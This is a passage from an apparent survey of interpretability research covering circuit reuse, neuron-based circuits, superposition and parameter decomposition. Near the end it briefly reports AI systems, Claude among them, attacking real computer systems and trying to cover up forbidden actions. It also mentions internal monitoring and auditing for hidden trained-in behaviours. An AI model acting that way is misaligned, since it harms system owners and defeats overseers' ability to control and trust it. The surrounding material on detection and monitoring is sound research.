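Addition is a clearer case of reuse because the tasks that share it look so different. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "6 + 9" feature in an academic citation, the predicted year changed to match the new sum, so the feature seems to do the same calculation there as in ordinary addition. Only the addition step is reused, though. A citation never states the addition problem, so other features must work out which numbers to add.

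Haiku's circuits for finding the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese also overlapped only in part. Besides the shared features, each circuit needs features specific to its language to recognise the question and produce the answer.

Programming languages provide a fixed list of concepts to compare. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared Python and Rust constructs in two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained it but differed in other ways, then kept the MLP units that were active on all of them. To separate units for the construct from units for the keyword, Wilam compared these prompts with a second set that used the same keyword outside its normal role, for example in a comment.

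Wilam paired seven constructs that exist in both Python and Rust. One model used shared units for six of the pairs, and the other did for all seven. The ranking of constructs by their share of dedicated units was also broadly similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the most distinctive activity was in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen and layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek, so researchers can't infer where one model handles a construct from where another does.

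Related tasks don't always share features, even within one model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that invite a wrong reading at first. For example, if "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, the bill is what the politician signed, but if it is followed by "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. They found that features for both readings were active at once, including some that detect grammatical subjects and objects, but that the model did not reuse these features to answer questions about what happened in the sentence.

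This is a useful counterexample, but its circuits were incomplete. Their faithfulness scores in Pythia-70M were 0.20 and 3.48, where a score of 1 would match the full model. Some features outside these circuits clearly matter, and the model might reuse those across tasks.

### Testing consistency and specificity

Most of these studies chose tasks that seemed likely to share parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead compared six tasks that range from closely related to unrelated:

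- two-digit addition
- true-or-false logic
- indirect object identification
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- easy school science questions
- harder school science questions

They used five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked all units by estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units, and once with individual neurons.

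A good description of how a model does a task should be consistent, meaning that the same units recur across examples. Li and Subramani measure this by reuse:

reuse = average over examples of (units in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit) / (units in the example's circuit)

The circuit should also matter to the task. Removing any large set of units does some damage, so they compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of unit types:

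necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Finally, a circuit should be specific to its task:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

Suppose a model normally gets every addition problem right. Ablating the random set lowers its accuracy to 80%, and ablating the addition circuit lowers it to 30%, so necessity is 0.5. If ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers addition accuracy to 35% on average, the specificity gap is 5 points, the difference between a 70-point drop and a 65-point drop. The addition circuit is necessary for addition, but hardly more so than the circuits for other tasks.

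Li and Subramani estimated the effects of units with two methods. EAP-IG averages gradients at points between two versions of a prompt, much as Marks and colleagues did for features. RelP needs only one backward pass but changes the rules for calculating gradients.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
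| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but cover very little of what the model uses on each example. Replacing ablated activity with an average value instead of zero gave the same pattern.

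The lack of specificity in the first two rows is partly due to the small number of units. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10% is about 24 units, close to the model's total of 26 MLPs. EAP-IG selected nearly all MLPs for every task, and in one Gemma model, the circuits for logic and indirect object identification were identical. Removing almost every MLP may make a model fail at everything, in which case the results can't show a difference between tasks.

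This doesn't explain the whole result, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contained more heads than MLPs and had gaps between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Much smaller circuits were sometimes more specific. With only the top 1% of units, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Addition also stood out when the researchers ablated only the units in one task's circuit that weren't in another's. Ablating the units exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive units reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

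The 3.9% reuse of neurons is small but higher than chance would produce. A neuron that reached the top 10% at random would appear in about a tenth of the examples, far below the half required to count as reused. Ablating the few neurons that did recur also caused large drops in accuracy on most tasks. Each task therefore seems to have a small common core of neurons, along with many others that change from example to example.

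### Whether dictionary features do better

Li and Subramani tested whether dictionary features, which researchers train to represent one thing each, combine the strengths of both kinds of circuit. They used Gemma 2 2B and published sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with more than 90% for heads and MLPs on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

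A task's circuit needed an average of 226 features, about a tenth of the 2,242 neurons needed when the circuit was built from neurons. Addition was a partial exception, as reuse was 41% for its features and 4% for its neurons. Larger dictionaries, which might have split features more finely, barely changed reuse in two of three tasks and lowered it slightly for addition.

Results on indirect object identification suggest why reuse is low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features chosen separately for each example reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by example.

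Low reuse of features across prompts doesn't rule out a common procedure, because the procedure may operate on different contents. A feature for "Matthew", for example, can't help with a sentence about two other people. Deng and colleagues found a group of China features that did recur across prompts, but those prompts were all about China. How consistently a task uses the same features therefore depends partly on how similar its examples are.

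### Shared algorithm or general machinery

A circuit can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For heads and MLPs, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when both were found with EAP-IG, and by about 0.38 when both were found with RelP. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A high overlap between two tasks may therefore reflect which units the method tends to select.

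To see what the tasks had in common, Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that were in all six EAP-IG circuits for Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen are MLPs, half of those in the model. The other three are attention heads:

- **Head 10 in layer 4** gives 76% of its attention to the marker that opens every text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Heads often attend to this marker when they have nothing useful to move.
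- **Head 21 in layer 9** divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attends unusually strongly to the answer labels.
- **Head 18 in layer 15** gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. In three of the tasks, much of this goes to the words that matter most: digits in addition, truth values in logic and names in indirect object identification.

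Most of this looks like machinery that any task would need. The researchers did not work out what the 14 MLPs do, but MLPs may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. The last head is harder to classify, because picking out the relevant words is useful for almost any task but could also be a real step that several tasks share.

Li and Subramani object that earlier studies treated overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out general-purpose components. The objection applies most strongly to Lan and colleagues, who took damage to arithmetic after ablation as evidence that it shares a circuit with sequence tasks. It applies less to Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads, so the MLPs that dominate Li and Subramani's overlap could not have inflated the 78% overlap they found. They also found little overlap with two unrelated tasks,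 and the inhibition heads affected the mover heads as expected from the name circuit.

A model can also use the same algorithm without using the same units. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the name task with those for the colour task in two larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the XL heads from the name task acted as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so different tasks may rely on different ones.

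Overlap between units is therefore a poor measure of whether two tasks share an algorithm, since it can overstate or understate the sharing. A better test is to find out what each unit contributes, then check whether changing it has the same effect on later units in both tasks. General-purpose components are still worth explaining, since many behaviours depend on them. For the same reason, editing them can have side effects. Li and Subramani note that changing a whole weight matrix to correct one fact could affect every other task that uses it.

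### Circuits for single prompts

Even one task may not have one circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and compared the results. Their method explains why a head attends from one token to another. It uses the fact that a head's attention score can be split into a sum over pairs of directions:

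score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

Here *x* is the vector at the token that is looking, and *y* is the vector at the token it looks at. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's weights. Each pair acts as a separate channel. The method has four steps:

1. Split *x* into the contributions of the token embedding and every earlier head and MLP.
2. Split each contribution again by channel, and estimate how much each piece increases the attention.
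3. Remove the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused it. Do the same for *y*.
4. Repeat the process for every earlier head that sent a signal.

Franco and colleagues applied this to indirect object identification, using two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups by wording. A single circuit diagram for the task would obscure the effect of name order in GPT-2 Small and of wording in Pythia-160M.

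GPT-2 Small uses head 9.9 to copy the answer whether it is the first or second name in a pair, but the head receives different signals in each case. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the answer comes first, this mark would point to the wrong name, and the head relies instead on more general signals about parallel or repeated structures.

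A comparison of heads alone would count head 9.9 as shared and miss the difference. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the difference, because a language model wrote the descriptions. By the researchers' test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small had a meaningful description, but only 31% did in Gemma 2 2B. The method also can't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so it may miss earlier steps that the two groups share.

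The same distinction between heads and signals appears across languages. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits in all four languages used many of the same heads. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names, regardless of language, so some signals must be common to several languages. Within each group, the circuits separated by language.

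The Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed. In general, the less closely related two languages were, the more their circuits differed, with a correlation of 0.88 in mGPT and 0.84 in Gemma 2 2B. These correlations are only suggestive, because four languages make just six pairs.

Differences between kinds of prompt might also account for some of the low reuse that Li and Subramani measured. Suppose a task has ten equally common kinds of prompt, and the model uses one circuit of 100 units for each kind. Twenty of those units are common to all ten circuits, and the other 80 are used only for that kind of prompt. Each of the 80 appears in only a tenth of the examples, so the task's circuit contains just the 20 common units, and reuse is 20% even though the model uses the same circuit for every prompt of a given kind.

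If this is what happens, a task has a small family of circuits, and averaging over examples hides most of them. If the units instead vary even between prompts of the same kind, there may be no stable circuit at that level of detail. Grouping prompts by kind and measuring reuse within each group would help tell these cases apart.

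## Neurons and weight components as alternative building blocks

Whether a circuit looks small, specific or reusable depends on the units used to build it. Learned dictionaries are imperfect units because no single dictionary is the correct one, and each leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. Two alternatives are the model's own neurons and weights. Most researchers gave up on neurons because so many of them each respond to several unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 argue that they gave up too early.

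### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons had to be far larger than circuits made of dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the difference in size came mostly from how earlier researchers compared the two.

An MLP computes the activations of its hidden neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of that output vector as neurons. But the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately and not to the output entries, and this favors separate roles for the hidden neurons during training. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

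They closed the remaining gap with RelP, the method that estimates each unit's effect in one backward pass. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and its activity is

g × σ(g) × u

where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) lies between 0 and 1 and works like a gate. Suppose *g* is 2 and *u* is 3. Then σ(g) is 0.88 and the activity is 5.28. Multiplying each sum by its ordinary gradient credits *g* with 6.54 and *u* with 5.28, a total of 11.8, which is more than twice the activity to be explained. RelP treats σ(g) as a fixed number, which lowers the credit for *g* to 5.28. It then halves both credits because the two sums multiply each other. Each gets 2.64, and together they account for exactly 5.28. RelP also freezes attention and rescaling, as attribution graphs do.

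Arora and colleagues tested neurons as building blocks for circuits, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. The model still chose the right verb form when every other neuron was fixed at its average, and its preference for that form almost disappeared when only those 200 were fixed. Circuits made of autoencoder features from the MLP outputs were no smaller.

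This undermines the claim that neuron circuits are necessarily large. The test is narrow, though, because the attention heads keep running and the task is to choose between two forms of one verb. The experiment also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs use transcoders.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced a circuit in which small sets of neurons handle individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the model's answer. Finding a comparable "Texas" step without a learned dictionary makes it less likely that the original step was an artifact of the transcoder, though the two experiments used different models.

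A neuron circuit has no error nodes, and researchers can trace it without training anything first. But Li and Subramani found that few of the neurons in a circuit recur from one example to the next, so small circuits don't guarantee a short description of a whole task.

### What a neuron does when it fires

A neuron that takes part in a circuit might still be unreadable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined this for the interpretability company Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The MLP layers in this kind of model contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

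For every token, the researchers set all but the most active neurons in the chosen experts to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats, that would be like lowering the probability of the correct next token from 50% to about 47%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activity above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The model hardly depends on weak responses, so the usual complaint that a neuron responds weakly to all sorts of text may matter less than it seems.

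Tigges and colleagues then looked for each neuron's roles by what it does in circuits:

1. Trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activity in a given context, and which later neurons use its output.
2. Treat the result as a small circuit around that neuron.
3. Cluster the small circuits from many contexts. Each cluster is a "mode", a distinct role that the neuron plays.

Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one Colorado neuron also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, but report that these roles are few.

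They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient, since even a vague description would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's activity token by token from the description, and the researchers replaced the real activity with the predictions. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The descriptions also helped to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

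In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector scaled by its activity, so negative activity reverses the vector's direction. The researchers read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic technique for identifying the concepts represented partway through a model.

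One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron promotes "John" in the model's output, although the subjects that activate it look unrelated. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. The figure also depends on the J-lens, and a contribution that the lens can't detect would be easy to miss. Even so, the "John" neuron and the two "green" features that Goel and colleagues compared both suggest that researchers should label a unit by its effects as well as by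 the text that activates it.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to relate neurons at different depths. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled it.

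### How many neurons a model needs

The most direct challenge to Goodfire's results concerns the 92.2% figure, which comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token in 23 open models to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose about sixfold across the Qwen3 models tested and only 1.4-fold across IBM's Granite models.

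Goodfire's own figure also omits Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this shared expert untouched. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget.

Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly similar tokens, a neuron there rarely receives any others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

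These measurements are a good reason not to generalise from the 92.2%, but they are weak evidence about whether a neuron can be understood. A larger model might use more neurons because it has more specific ones. The counts also serve different purposes, since Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons to explain a choice between two verb forms, while 286,000 is the number needed to keep all of a large model's predictions nearly intact. Neurons could be enough to explain one decision, but a complete account of a large model would have to cover hundreds of thousands of active neurons at every token, however readable each one is.

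Older evidence against neurons comes from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. The components explained the network more completely and were easier to interpret. One possible objection is that AlexNet's design is old, and recent work on another early image model gives this objection some support.

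### What becomes of superposition

The other model is InceptionV1, in which researchers first described many of the phenomena that led them to the idea of superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's unreadable neurons. The essay is partly a retraction, since Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, the paper that introduced circuits.

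Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable throughout, although the smaller ones should have been harder to interpret if networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

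Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures of inputs to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

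For language models, the evidence is less settled. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The percentages depend on how much weak activity the researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

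Many researchers still accept superposition. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for it ample and try to explain why it arises. Part of the disagreement comes from treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are not in superposition because they are at right angles and don't outnumber the neurons.

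The argument also depends on the part of the model in question. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for the model to correct efficiently.

This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. A model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors would overlap there even if every neuron had only one meaning. Turner and colleagues also found interference weights between ordinary tokens, as one would expect if there is overlap in the stream. Readable neurons would therefore remove one reason to train dictionaries on MLPs, but not the original reason to train them on the residual stream.

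### Splitting weights into pieces

Neurons and dictionary features describe a model's activity, while parameter decomposition describes its weights, the numbers the model uses to compute that activity. The method is based on the idea that a model uses only some of what its weights can do on any one input, so it should be possible to split the weights into parts and find out which ones the model needs for each input.

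Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction *v* and writes one direction *u*. Given an input *x*, it computes how far *x* points along *v* and adds that multiple of *u* to the output. If *x* is perpendicular to *v*, the term can be removed without changing the output for that input. A matrix can be split into more terms than it has rows or columns, so the method can find terms that work on overlapping features.

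An infinite number of such sums add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, training follows these steps:

1. A separate small network looks at the model's activity and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a number, called a mask, somewhere between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0 can be removed, kept or kept in part.
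3. Training adjusts the pieces and the importances so that the model's predictions stay close to the original whatever the masks.
4. Further penalties favour low importances, pieces that matter on few inputs, and a small remainder.

The third step is demanding because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises the score for "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a simple ablation test. But the masks can remove unimportant pieces in any combination, and removing only one of these would change the score by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

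The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced a piece for metal with near copies for steel, iron and gold, and marked only one as important at a time, the masks would often leave the iron and gold copies on too when the text was about steel. The output would then be too strong. Braun and colleagues tested this by giving the method between half and four times the usual number of pieces. The number it used stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries kept producing more features.

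### From random masks to adversarial ones

An earlier version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, stored every component as a full set of the model's weights, which took too much memory for large models. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025) introduced the rank-one pieces and drew the masks at random. Researchers used it on toy models and on a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

Random masks can miss harmful combinations. If the predictions fail only when a particular set of 20 pieces is off and another 20 are on, random sampling will almost never produce that combination. The 2026 version, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, also uses gradients to search for the most damaging masks and trains the pieces to withstand them.

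Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the tables for input and output tokens. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Linsefors counts this as evidence against superposition among neurons, because the MLPs have 12,288 neurons, more than the number of pieces in use even when attention pieces are included. But the model is small, and the count would be stronger evidence if the pieces reproduced its behaviour more accurately.

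| What remains of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Pieces multiplied by random masks | 2.84 |
| Pieces multiplied by their importances | 2.99 |

Using only the important pieces gives a loss of 2.99, no better than the original model had achieved after about 9% of its training, so these pieces omit a lot. The decomposition also fails when an attacker searches for harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, when the output had nothing to do with the original. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks might not be desirable. Even so, a piece labelled unimportant may matter when enough other pieces change.

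VPD compares mildly favourably with transcoders. When the researchers trained each method in its usual way, VPD preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active units. That advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective, though VPD did better than the others when tested on an objective not used in training. A language model rated VPD's components about as coherent as transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

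### Attention spread across several heads

Parameter decomposition is most distinctive in attention layers, where researchers have usually treated whole heads as units. Kamath and colleagues write one head's attention score as a sum over pairs of dictionary features, while Braun and colleagues write it as a sum over pairs of weight pieces, one on the query side and one on the key side. Each piece covers all the heads in a layer, so a single pair can describe what several heads do together.

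In the second layer of their model, one query piece is active on nearly every token. What it does depends on the key piece it combines with:

- With a key piece that is also nearly always active, it directs attention to the previous few tokens. Removing this pair's contribution ended the attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. One head does this most strongly, and earlier researchers would have called it the "previous token head".
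- With a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it directs attention back to the last boundary in the text. Some heads look for a nearby boundary and others for a distant one.

A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" works more selectively. It combines with a key piece for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is", and with another key piece, mainly for "there", to detect phrases such as "there are". Both pairs act mainly in one head, and a second head contributes less. The detector is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

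The results suggest that an attention head is often the wrong unit for a circuit. A head that appears in the circuits of two tasks may contribute a different piece to each, and one mechanism may be spread over heads that a head-by-head comparison treats as separate. Comparing pieces like these might reveal sharing that Merullo and colleagues couldn't see by comparing heads, but nobody seems to have tested this on their tasks.

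### Tracing and editing with weight pieces

Braun and colleagues also built attribution graphs out of weight pieces. Given "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. To find the pieces responsible, they again searched for the smallest set that preserved this one prediction under adversarial masks. The graph has 150 pieces and two main routes: attention carries information about the princess's gender to the next token, and the verb "lost" makes a pronoun more likely. When they ablated a single attention piece on the gender route, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

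The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Both graphs contain the route from the verb, but the prince graph lacks the route for femaleness. The two sentences therefore use partly the same circuit, with one component replaced by another.

A simpler search without adversarial masks needed only six pieces, which predicted "her" with a probability of 90%, higher than the full model. When the other pieces were masked adversarially, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they don't show how the model suppresses other answers. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the circuit literature, because researchers usually test a circuit with everything outside it removed in one fixed way. Even the graph of 150 pieces isn't complete, since adversarial masks reduced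 the probability of "her" from 59% to 44%.

Some mechanisms are also spread across several pieces. The model gave a closing angle bracket a 55% probability after "< u , v". Ablating one of the two most important MLP pieces reduced this to 16%, ablating the other reduced it to 24%, and ablating both reduced it to 5%. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still had the information that something was open, but not which kind of bracket.

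The pieces add up to the model's real weights, so researchers can edit them permanently, whereas steering has to change the model's activity every time it runs. As a proof of concept, Braun and colleagues rewrote the part of their model that predicts emoticons. This shows that editing the pieces can change a model predictably, but one edit to a small model is little evidence about editing facts or behaviours in a large one.

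Each piece belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that runs through several layers needs many pieces. Braun and colleagues therefore developed a way to group into larger components the pieces that the model uses together. They rarely used these clusters, because most individual pieces were already readable. It is still unknown whether clusters would be needed for larger models, or whether they would match anything like a feature family.

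### Anthropic's change of priorities

Much of the work on dictionaries, transcoders and attribution graphs came from Anthropic, whose interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team had moved away from this aim over the past year. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

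One reason is that researchers may soon learn less from what models write, because models increasingly solve problems without spelling out their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. If so, monitoring will have to rely more on internal activity. Another reason is that researchers need to investigate actual misbehaviour. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such an incident often requires finding out what the model was representing when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape future models.

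Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by results.

Neither change settles which units are best, and practical work may not need the same units as a complete explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training. They also helped show that most tested methods for making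 a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.
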